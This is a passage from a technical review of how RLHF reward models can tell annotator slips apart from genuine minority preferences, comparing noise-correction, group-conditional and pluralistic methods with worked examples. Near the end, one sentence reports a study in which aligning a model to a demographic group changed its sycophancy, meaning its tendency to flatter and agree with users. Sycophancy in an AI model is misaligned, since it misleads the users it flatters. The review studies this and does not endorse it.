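The paper's best-known figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and treated a rating of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. Some close verdicts would also flip if the panels came from a random half, but the paper doesn't report how many.

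Ghafouri and colleagues' practical advice is sounder than this estimate. They recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between, which compares people with themselves instead of with the majority. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split, both groups slip 10% of the time, so both would repeat 82% of their choices, even on contested comparisons. A developer who weighted annotators by their repeat rates would therefore treat the two groups equally. Repeating items can't reveal that two groups consistently read a word like "helpful" differently, which requires other tests. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such weighting improves a reward model.

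### Finding suspect labels one at a time

If errors depend on the item, developers can look for them without knowing anything about the annotators. SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published in May, does this by comparing each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. It works on single responses with good or bad labels, instead of pairs. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of things, in this case recorded labels and predictions. The cost of matching label i with prediction j is

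cost = (distance between texts i and j)² + loss(label i, prediction j)

SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the labels to the model's predictions, leaves out those that are hardest to match, and trains on the rest. It repeats this as the predictions change. Suppose a response is labeled "bad", but the model gives similar responses a 90% chance of being good. Matching the label to one of those predictions adds a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a "good" label. Matching it to a "bad" prediction for an unrelated text would reduce that loss but add a penalty for the distance between the texts.

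Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, to decide how much data to leave out. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, another collection of human preferences, but only 1.44% to 6.09% in three other datasets. It probably overestimates the number of mistakes in HH-RLHF. The annotators did not all judge by the same criterion, so similar responses can have opposite labels for good reasons. HH-RLHF also records comparisons, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled when Cleanlab considers it alone.

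A minority preference could be flagged in the same way. Pan and colleagues assume that each text has one true reward and that similar texts have similar true rewards. In the 80/20 example, 13.2% of all labels contradict the majority's answer. A filter that removed exactly those labels would leave B with no support on contested comparisons, and 27% of the removed labels would be real minority preferences. The minority's labels on other comparisons would keep their full weight, which they would not under group error rates. The minority's preference could also survive if its members supplied most of the labels for some kind of text, because the model's predictions for that kind of text would follow their labels.

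Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when noise follows a systematic pattern, as a shared preference does. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. However, this test did not include a group with different tastes.

In October, a team with some of the same members published a method that corrects labels instead of dropping them. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate two flip rates for every item, one in each direction, and put them into the surrogate loss that Wang, Liu and Levy used with group rates. To estimate the rates, they need a small set of clean labels, which made up 5% of the training data in their experiments. They adjust the rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar texts.

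On HelpSteer, the resulting reward model explained 34% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 10% when it used a single flip rate instead of item-specific ones. This advantage is unsurprising, because the researchers had made the flip rates vary from item to item. Language models trained with either method's rewards also scored better on safety tests.

CleanRM's own example shows how a preference can be counted as noise. It compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. Pan and colleagues say that both are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important. Yet they suppose that the "true preference" favours practical help, so an annotator who values empathy more supplies a noisy label.

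The outcome therefore depends on who supplies the clean labels. In the 80/20 example, 26% of the labels on contested comparisons favour B. If the clean labels come from a majority vote, nearly all of them favour A, and CleanRM would treat almost every label for B as a flip. If the clean labels come from both groups, and the developer removes slips by asking each person twice, about 20% of them favour B. A flip rate of 10% in each direction would then explain the difference between the two sets of labels, and B would keep the 20% support it should have.

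## The case for learning a separate reward for each group

Even when a correction preserves B's true 20% support, that figure is an average across groups that doesn't match the preferences of anyone in the minority, and the trained system will still rarely give B. A group-conditional reward model avoids this averaging by correcting each group's labeling errors and learning that group's preferences separately.

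The chance that a member of group g picks B over A is

P(g picks B) = η_g + (1 − 2η_g) × logistic(r_g(B) − r_g(A))

Here η_g is the group's slip rate, r_g is its reward, and "logistic" is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the earlier formula for flipped labels, with a separate reward and slip rate for each group.

The model that critics object to replaces r_g with one shared reward r, which rules out contested comparisons. If the shared reward favours A, every group with an error rate below 50% must also favour A, though less strongly if its error rate is high. The table shows what each model predicts for a contested comparison in the 80/20 example.

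| Share of labels for B | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Actual labels | 10% | 90% |
| Shared reward, error rates of 10% and 26% | 16% | 29% |
| Separate rewards, slip rates of 10% | 10% | 90% |

Where the groups disagree, the shared model can only treat the minority's labels as an unlikely series of mistakes. An error rate above 50% would fit those labels better, but it would also predict that the minority usually picks the worse response on the four in five comparisons where the groups agree.

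Learning a separate reward for each group doesn't by itself determine the group's slip rate. A group that picks B 70% of the time may have a reward gap of 1.1 and a slip rate of 10%, or a gap of 0.85 and no slips. Asking the same people the same questions again is one way to tell which is true.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use nearly the same formula without knowing who belongs to which group. They allow for a share of random choices, as Christiano and colleagues did, and assume that every other choice follows one of several hidden orderings. They mostly analysed choices made by language models, but also people's answers to dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Fitting those answers required the equivalent of 2.6 orderings. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well and did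 worse with five.

### Finding the groups and helping the worst-off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a system trained on one shared reward serves each distinctive group less well than a system trained on that group's own reward could. The minimum shortfall is proportional to ε × (1 − s), where s is the group's share of the annotators and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. For equally distinctive groups, the minimum is four times as large for a group with 20% of the annotators as for one with 80%.

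Their method doesn't need demographic information. It works like this:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeat step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the AI system. At each step, find the group whose reward for the system's answers is lowest, and change the system to raise it.

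Like Dawid-Skene, this method alternates between two sets of estimates. But it fits a different reward model to an annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority, whereas Dawid-Skene would give them a low reliability score.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators, played by GPT-4 under instructions to prefer certain kinds of answer. With 60 of these annotators from two groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. They also trained a single shared reward on different mixtures of the groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

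| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one majority, the shared reward already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

They then compared the trained systems with the starting model, using GPT-4 as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, the MaxMin system won an average of 57% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, and a system trained on a 10:1 shared reward won 45%. By the majority's preferences, the figures were 57% and 55%, so helping the minority doesn't seem to have hurt the majority. However, each test used only 50 prompts, so any single result has a margin of error of about 14 points. The paper describes learning the separate rewards from evenly split groups. If the MaxMin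 systems used those rewards, the fairer comparison is with the shared reward trained on an even split, which won 53% for the minority.

### Groups with few labels

A method for protecting minorities has to work when the minority is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin needed a minority share of about 20% to serve both groups about equally well. The error in a group's reward falls in proportion to the square root of its number of labels, so if a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward will have about ten times the error of one learned from the whole dataset.

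Their remedy is to learn some features from everybody and only the weights from each group:

r_g = w_g1 × f_1 + w_g2 × f_2 + … + w_gK × f_K

For film reviews, f_1 might score how positive a review is and f_2 how short it is. The majority's labels help the model recognise a positive review, so the minority's few labels only have to show how much the minority cares about positivity. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

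Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and maths problems. For the maths problems, the majority mostly wanted short solutions, while the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed by guiding questions. The researchers generated both groups' preferences with formulas. The table gives the minority's average score for the trained system's answers.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
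|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both methods fell short of systems trained on the groups' true rewards, which scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. Shared features helped most when the minority was tiny. On maths, fully separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features reflected what the majority cared about.

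The paper's theory underestimates the error in the rewards of very small groups. One of its lemmas implies that the error in every group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. But only a group's own labels show how it weighs the features, so it would be impossible to estimate the weights of a group with no labels.

Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, and PRISM has only 1,500 participants. A developer can add up separate adjustments for age, gender and other attributes, as GroupAnno does for error rates, but this assumes that an older woman's preferences are the sum of an age effect and a gender effect.

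### Reweighting groups, and a problem with slips

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the language model directly on preferences, as DPO does, without a reward model. They add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can still give different groups different answers, and they give more weight to groups on which its loss is higher. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and the model's loss is 0.9 on the first group's labels and 0.4 on the second's. If the method updates both weights at once with a step size of 1, it multiplies them by e^0.9 and e^0.4 and rescales them to 62% and 38%.

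Ramesh and colleagues tested reweighting with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. But the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which removed minority preferences within each country before training began. They also say that the method offers little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it may lower average performance.

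Slips also complicate reweighting by loss. Even a perfect model can't predict misclicks, so its loss is higher on a careless group's labels. On comparisons where all of a group's members prefer the same response, the lowest achievable loss is 0.50 with a slip rate of 20% and 0.20 with a slip rate of 5%. Reweighting by loss would keep adding weight to the more careless group even after the model had learned both groups' preferences perfectly. A developer could prevent this by first estimating the slip rates and subtracting the unavoidable loss.

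### Types learned from individual choices

The groups need not be demographic. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the reward model receives along with the prompt and response. Training adjusts the embeddings and the reward model together. In one version each annotator has an independent embedding, and in another annotators belong to clusters with similar tastes. The idea comes from crowdsourcing research, which uses the same structures to describe the errors of individuals and clusters. Applied to preferences, these structures let the model learn how a particular person consistently disagrees with others.

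Other methods differ mainly in how they represent a person. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Variational preference learning uses a neural network to encode a user's preferences as a hidden variable, and PAL represents each user as a weighted mixture of typical preference profiles. The paper notes that researchers have tested both largely on synthetic or image preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also builds each annotator's reward from shared components, then treats the resulting reward models as potential members of a jury.

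Learning types requires several labels from each person. If half the annotators pick A and half pick B, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two groups with strong and opposite preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, while two can reveal the mixture of types under mild conditions. Developers who want to learn types should therefore record which labels came from the same person, even if they record nothing else about that person.

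Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do not need even this. They learn a small set of reward functions whose weighted votes match how annotators split on each pair. In the 80/20 example, one function with 80% of the weight would score A higher on contested comparisons, and another with 20% would score B higher. They prove that the number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators. However, infinitely many sets can produce the same splits, so a learned function need not correspond to any real group.

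This method also reproduces labeling slips unless the developer corrects for them first. In the 80/20 example, a set of rewards that matched the uncorrected labels perfectly would give B 26% of the votes on contested comparisons instead of 20%.

### Losing a preference inside a group's own reward

Oh and colleagues provide the best test on real people. They used PRISM to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out most countries because those had too few participants. They started from two general reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries. The last column covers only pairs where the annotator's choice contradicts the general OpenAssistant model.

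| Reward model | OpenAssistant, all pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 62.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Trained on each country's labels | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27.4% |
| The same, with weights | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| With weights and filtering, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% | 28.7% |

Training on a country's own labels improved the small model by 3.6 points but the larger one by only 0.3. These gains are much smaller than the simulated experiments suggest. The simulated groups had sharply different tastes, whereas tastes within one country vary a great deal.

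The weights in the last two rows bring back the problem that separate rewards are meant to solve. Oh and colleagues reason that a label is more likely to be a mistake if it strongly contradicts the general model. If the general model favours the rejected response by a gap of d, they give the label a weight of

weight = e^(−d/β)

where β controls how quickly the weight falls. Labels that agree with the general model keep a weight of 1. With β = 1, a gap of 1 reduces the weight to 0.37 and a gap of 3 reduces it to 0.05. They say that they don't assume the general model is correct, but the weights still penalise disagreement with it.

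In the 80/20 example, suppose the general model has learned the correct 20% support for B. The minority's labels for B then get a weight of 0.25, while its accidental labels for A get full weight. The minority's own reward model would learn 69% support for B (0.225/0.325), although 90% of the minority's labels are for B. If the general model gave B only 7% support, as the shared-preference correction did, the weight would fall to 0.075. The minority's own model would then learn 40% support for B and rank A above it, although nobody in the minority wants A.

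Filtering does the opposite and removes labels that agree with the general model. A model trained only on a group's disagreements learns an exaggerated version of the group's preferences. Used alone, filtering raised accuracy on contradicting pairs to 63.0% but reduced accuracy on all pairs to 46.9%.

Pairwise calibration has a similar weakness. To keep out extreme views, it lets developers remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with randomly chosen annotators much more often than the best single function does. If annotators record their preferences without slips, the majority's function in the 80/20 example disagrees with a random annotator on 4% of comparisons, and the minority's on 16%. If calibration is perfect and the developer sets the limit at three times the lowest rate, the cut-off is 12%, so the method removes the minority's function and keeps the majority's.

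Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, train a single model to express no strong preference on disputed pairs. They first estimate the annotators' consensus repeatedly, giving no weight to anyone whose answer is too far from it. A small group that consistently differs could therefore be excluded before its disagreement is counted as a dispute.

### Two groups and three answers

Separate rewards preserve what each group wants but don't determine what the system should do. For example, 80% of annotators for the earlier question about moving an ageing mother into a care home might be under 30, and the rest over 60. Answer A stresses the asker's own health and job. Answer B does too, but also explains how to stay closely involved in the mother's care. Answer C gives family duty and the asker's needs equal space. The rewards in this example are invented.

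| Answer | Reward, under 30 | Reward, over 60 | Weighted average | Share who rank it first | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.2 | **80%** | −1.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | **2.3** | 0% | 1.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20% | **2.0** |

With the same labels, the winner depends only on the rule. Answer A wins a majority vote, B has the highest population-weighted average, and C wins under maximin, the rule behind MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the answer with the highest minimum reward. An ordinary pooled reward would also rank A first if annotators compared every pair equally often.

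The rules also rely on information that comparisons don't contain. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so we could add 3 to all of the older group's rewards without changing any predicted choice. Its rewards would become 2.0, 4.5 and 5.0, and maximin would pick B. If we added 5 instead, maximin would pick A. To apply maximin, a developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group. One option is to set each group's favourite answer to zero and measure losses from there. B then wins because each group loses only 0.5. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and make groups comparable by restricting the form of the reward, but this restriction isn't evidence about which group is worse off.

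The weighted average doesn't depend on these constants, but it does depend on the size of the gaps, which slips can distort. Suppose the older annotators slip 20% of the time and the younger ones never do. The older group prefers B to A by a true gap of 2.5, but without correction its labels on this pair imply a gap of only 1.1. That is too small to outweigh the younger group's preference for A, so A ranks above B. Correcting the older group's slips puts B back ahead. This is a good reason to estimate each group's error rate separately, as long as those rates measure slips and not disagreement with the majority.

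With more than two groups, a majority vote may have no winner. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a method called a maximal lottery, which chooses an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. In this example, it would choose each answer a third of the time. This treats the groups equally, but most people don't get their favourite.

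### When each user can have a different answer

When advice affects only the person who asked for it, a developer can often avoid the choice. The system can give A to users known to share the younger group's preferences and C to those known to share the older group's, so nobody has to be outvoted. The care home question is only a partial example, because the answer also affects the mother.

Other systems need one policy for everyone. A public encyclopaedia entry has one text, and a content moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down. A chatbot also needs a default for users it knows nothing about. Li, Lipton and Leqi give these users a generic embedding, so they again get a pooled preference.

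Showing several answers can help when users have time to compare them. The system can also sample, following each group's reward in proportion to the group's size. But if 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer C, sampling gives users their favourite only 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% if everyone gets A. The minority gets C a fifth of the time instead of never, but the majority loses more in total than the minority gains.

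Choosing a user's reward from their demographic group also risks stereotyping. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that demographic attributes explain only part of people's preferences. People who match on every recorded attribute can still disagree sharply. Oh and colleagues warn that a national average can hide minorities within a country. A developer could start with the group's reward and let the user's own choices quickly override it, much as GroupAnno does with error rates. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) finds that aligning a model with a demographic group also changes its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree with users, even on prompts with no demographic information. The size and pattern of the change differ between groups.

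Demographic rewards also require developers to collect sensitive attributes such as religion or ethnicity. Learning types from people's choices requires only an anonymous identifier for each annotator, so it is the better option where people have supplied enough labels. Some privacy risk remains, because a learned type may correlate closely with religion even if nobody recorded it. *APPA* (2026) uses a federated approach that lets groups keep their raw data to themselves, but developers still have to obtain or infer a user's group to give different groups different answers.

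Finally, some preferences should be left out of every reward. If a group reliably prefers answers that insult an ethnic minority, an accurate group reward will score those answers highly, and maximin training will push the model to satisfy the group however small it is. Personal rewards can also reinforce a user's existing views, which is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prefer a small set of reward functions to one for every user. But neither problem justifies treating unusual preferences as errors. Outlier removal depends only on how rare a view is, so it would delete the older group's preference about care homes as readily as a preference for insults. A developer who wants to exclude insults can instead apply a written rule against them to everyone's answers. The group's labels on other questions then keep their full weight, and outsiders can see the rule and dispute it.

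## Whether data can tell an error from a different preference

To correct labels without erasing preferences, a developer has to know which labels for B are errors and which reflect actual preferences. Most preference datasets contain one forced choice per person on each comparison. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of such data can distinguish the two.

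They describe a comparison by three numbers. The average preference measures how far people lean towards one response overall. The stable component, here called S, measures how much people differ from one another in their chance of choosing A, and runs from 0 (everyone has the same chance) to 1 (half always choose A and half always choose B). The third number is the share of responses that would be "neither" if the task allowed it. Forced choices reveal only the average. All four populations below give A 74% of the labels:

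| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves when asked again | Would answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, everyone slips 10% of the time | 38.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A at random 74% of the time | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| 74% always choose A, 26% always choose B | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 48% always choose A, 52% have no preference and toss a coin | 38.5% | 26% | 52% |

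A developer should treat these populations differently. In the first, a good correction lowers B's share from 26% to 20%. In the third, any correction removes real preferences. In the fourth, nobody wants B.

The theorem also gives the ranges of possible values. If a is the share of labels for A minus the share for B, the "neither" share can be anything up to 1 − |a|, and S can be anything up to 1 − a² minus the "neither" share. Here a is 0.48, so up to 52% of responses could be hidden "neither" answers, and S could be anywhere from 0 to 0.77. More labels don't narrow these ranges. If two populations produce the same forced choices, any test based on those choices alone will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

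### Asking the same people twice

If each person has a fixed chance p of choosing A on this comparison and gives each answer independently, we can calculate S from repeated labels using an identity.

1. Someone who answers twice contradicts themselves with probability 2p(1 − p), or 2p − 2p². Across everyone, this averages 2 × (average of p) − 2 × (average of p²).
2. Two people picked at random each choose A with a probability equal to the average of p. They disagree with probability 2 × (average of p) − 2 × (average of p)².
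3. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves 2 × [(average of p²) − (average of p)²], which is twice the variance of p.

Saravanan and colleagues score A as +1 and B as −1. This scale is twice as wide as the 0-to-1 probability scale, so the variance on it is four times as large, and the difference in step 3 equals S/2.

In the first population, p is 0.9 for 80% of people and 0.1 for the rest. Different annotators disagree 38.5% of the time, and individuals contradict themselves 18% of the time. The gap of 20.5 points gives an S of 0.41. In the second population, both rates are 38.5%, so S is zero. The calculation doesn't require a true answer, a majority to compare against or demographic information, so it is a much safer starting point than agreement with a majority vote.

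The test requires people to answer each repeated question afresh. Suppose everyone chooses at random, but on a quarter of the repeats people remember their earlier answer and copy it. Self-disagreement then falls to 28.9%, and the test gives an S of 0.19 when the true value is zero. Spacing the repeats further apart reduces this error, but it also gives preferences more time to drift, which lowers the estimate.

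The two rates must also come from the same comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time, and the ten people who repeated their choices in the chatbot study disagreed with themselves 32% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a negative variance, which is impossible.

### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues use the estimates to decide how to handle disagreement. They ask for more information if the "neither" share is above a threshold, personalise if it isn't but S is above a threshold, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. For a single comparison whose true values are at least 0.15 from both thresholds, their formulas guarantee the right decision 95% of the time with about 27,200 forced choices, 6,800 repeated pairs and 430 answers from people who could say "neither".

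No developer will collect that much data on one comparison, but the guarantee covers the worst case. If the first two populations in the table were known to be the only possibilities, about 50 people answering twice would be enough to tell them apart. For each comparison, the paper's simulations used 512 forced choices, at most 64 repeats, and at most 64 answers with "neither" allowed. With all three kinds of data, the rule reliably identified the right action. Without the "neither" option, it misidentified missing preferences, and without repeats, it confused noise with stable disagreement. All of these tests used synthetic data built from the paper's assumptions, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real annotators behave.

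A cheaper design is to have two people label every comparison and one of them label it again later, then average the two disagreement rates, between people and within one person, over a topic. The identity holds for each comparison, so it also holds for the average. But averaging over too broad a set of comparisons hides the dispute. If one comparison in five is contested, as in the 80/20 example, the gap for the whole dataset is only 4 points, while looking at care home questions separately would show the full 20.5.

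### Letting annotators say "neither"

Repeating a question can't show whether someone lacks a preference, because a person who has no view and picks at random gives the same pattern of answers as a person who has two equally strong inclinations and acts on one or the other each time. Allowing a "neither" answer separates these two cases, but it doesn't show whether the people who do choose would choose the same way again. Developers who want to estimate how many people have no view, conflicting inclinations or a stable preference need both repeated questions and a "neither" option.

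*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) discusses a dataset in which annotators could mark a text as very unclear instead of assigning an emotion. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, or 1.6%. The paper argues that this answer is informative, since the annotator has neither rejected every emotion nor skipped the item. The low rate doesn't prove that annotators nearly always had a view, because paid workers may avoid an option that looks like giving up.

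A single "neither" button also combines different reasons for not choosing. A person may find two responses equally good, or may be unable to weigh accuracy in one against kindness in the other. Saravanan and colleagues show that the button reveals only the combined total, so a developer who wants to distinguish these reasons has to offer a separate answer for each.

Their analysis of forced choice is also optimistic, because it assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either response. If 40% have no preference and 70% of them pick the longer response, its share is 8 points higher than it would be under an even split. Showing the responses in random order cancels out the effect of a habit of clicking the first one, but not of a habit of choosing the longer one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no habit of clicking the first response among its annotators.

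### What group labels add without repeats

An annotator's group stays the same from one answer to the next, so a real difference between groups sets a minimum for S. In the 80/20 example, the majority chooses B 10% of the time and the minority 90%, and this difference accounts for the full 0.41. Demographic groups are rarely so uniform. Suppose 60% of annotators over 60 and 10% of those under 30 prefer B, and the older annotators are again a fifth of the total. B's overall support is still 20%, but the difference between the groups now accounts for only 0.10 of the same 0.41. The rest comes from differences within the groups, which can be detected only with repeats or linked answers.

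Different choices could also come from different error rates. But a careless annotator should make errors about as often on care homes as on tax forms, and can't do worse than chance on a binary choice. Suppose minority annotators contradict the majority on 26% of all comparisons, and on 18 of the 20 about care homes. If 26% were a constant error rate, 18 or more contradictions in 20 comparisons would occur about three times in a billion. Even people clicking at random would produce that many only once in 5,000 tries. The disagreement about care homes is therefore systematic, though it could come from a misreading of the instructions as easily as from a preference.

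When a group's departures from the expected answer are concentrated in one topic but stay below 50%, they are harder to interpret, because some topics are difficult. Suppose a group departs from the expected answer on 10% of easy comparisons and 40% of legal ones. If all its members are guessing more on legal questions, each will contradict themselves 48% of the time when asked the same question twice. If some of them firmly hold a different view and everyone slips 10% of the time, self-disagreement will stay at 18%. Repeating a small number of legal comparisons would therefore do much to help the developer distinguish the two explanations.

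Real disagreement is often uneven in this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. Among 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, 405 split them only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This is good evidence against a single flip rate but weaker evidence against the disagreement being error, because a confusion matrix can represent people mixing up similar categories, such as leopards and jaguars, more often than distant ones.

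### Weak preferences and frequent slips

Asking people the same question repeatedly separates differences between people from variation in one person's answers, but it doesn't show what causes that variation. Suppose Dana chooses A over B 74% of the time, however often we ask. She may have a mild preference for A, with a reward gap of 1.05, and never misclick. Or she may have a strong preference, with a gap of 2.2 that would make her choose A 90% of the time, and misclick on a fifth of her answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). In both cases, two of her answers to the same question would disagree 38.5% of the time.

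The explanations lead to very different behavior in the trained system. With the penalty strength used earlier, the mild preference makes the system give A about 8 times as often as B, and the strong preference makes it give A 81 times as often.

Easy comparisons can separate errors from a different preference. If one response is excellent and the other is gibberish, Dana will choose correctly about 99% of the time if she is careful, but never more than 80% of the time if she slips on a fifth of her answers. The model that Chawla and colleagues fit relies on the same idea, since a fixed rate of random choice limits how often either response can be chosen. This assumes that the rate is the same for every comparison, which may be false. If people take less care over pairs that seem not to matter, the easy comparisons will give the wrong slip rate for the hard ones.

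Confusing errors with different preferences would matter for a method in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows how to learn the average reward from data in which every type of user labels every comparison, using only the comparisons on which all types chose the same response. It also proves that, with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that recovers the best system must ignore the disagreements. The unanimous choices still contain information about both sides' preferences. In the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose against their own preference more often when it is weak, so when types prefer different responses, the response that wins more of the unanimous votes is the one whose supporters care more.

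Misclicks distort the inference. Suppose there are two equally large types of people, one preferring A by a gap of 4 and the other preferring B by a gap of 1. Without slips, unanimous votes correctly imply a combined gap of 3 in favour of A. If everyone also slips 10% of the time, the implied gap falls to 1.3. The strong preference is understated most, because slips by the people who hold it look like indifference.

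### Linking a person's answers, or offering three responses

Developers may not need to ask anyone the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous choices to recover how much reward gaps vary between people, but that pairs of choices made by the same person are enough. They train a model to predict how one person will answer two different comparisons, then apply it to two copies of the same comparison. In the 80/20 example, it should predict a 17% probability that a random person would choose B both times. Subtracting the square of B's 26% share, which is 6.8%, leaves 10.2 points. This is the variance of p, which developers could also get by actually repeating the question. However, the estimate relies on a prediction about repeated questions, which the data never contained.

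Another approach is to ask each person to choose among three responses instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one such choice per person can reveal the mixture of tastes in a population. Suppose half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. When people choose among all three, A and C get 44% each and B gets 12%, whereas an indifferent population would give each a third.

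The proof assumes unlimited users, varied responses and a reward that adds up known features of each response. The gain was modest in a simulation of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, but lowered it for the third personality from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels and much more data reached 71% to 77%. Even if this method finds a mixture of tastes, one of the "tastes" could be a shared misunderstanding.

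### A misreading or a value

Ben, who applied the wrong InstructGPT rules, and Carla, who disliked a condescending tone, would both pass a repeat test. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a high S may reflect either people's values or different readings of the task. Telling these apart requires a different kind of data.

The simplest evidence is the annotator's reason for a choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* had annotators tick whether the response they chose was more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better in some other way. If Ben had ticked "less harmful" at a stage when helpfulness was supposed to come first, his supervisor could have spotted the problem. The study also recorded how people read. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests indecision. Annotators who agreed with others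 re-read more often, and the paper takes this as a sign of quality. That interpretation is risky for minorities because it uses agreement to judge who read well.

A clearer explanation of the rules would change Ben's answer but not Carla's. A developer can test this on whole groups by giving the explanation to a random half of each group and checking whether the gap between the groups is smaller among those who received it. The wording has to be neutral, because workers who fear for their pay may treat a clarification as a hint about the desired answer.

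Test designers have a related method, called differential item functioning, for finding questions that work differently for different groups. They match people from two groups by overall score, then check whether the groups still answer a particular question differently. For example, a maths problem about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are equally good at maths.

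For preference data, the matching score could be the number of correct answers on 20 factual check questions. Suppose that among annotators with 19 or 20 right, 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones choose A, and that the gap is similar at lower scores. General carelessness can't explain this gap, because the annotators being compared are equally careful. But the method only flags the question, so somebody still has to find out whether the older annotators read a word differently or wanted something else. The method also depends on check questions that work equally well for both groups, and it will miss a difference that affects every question alike.

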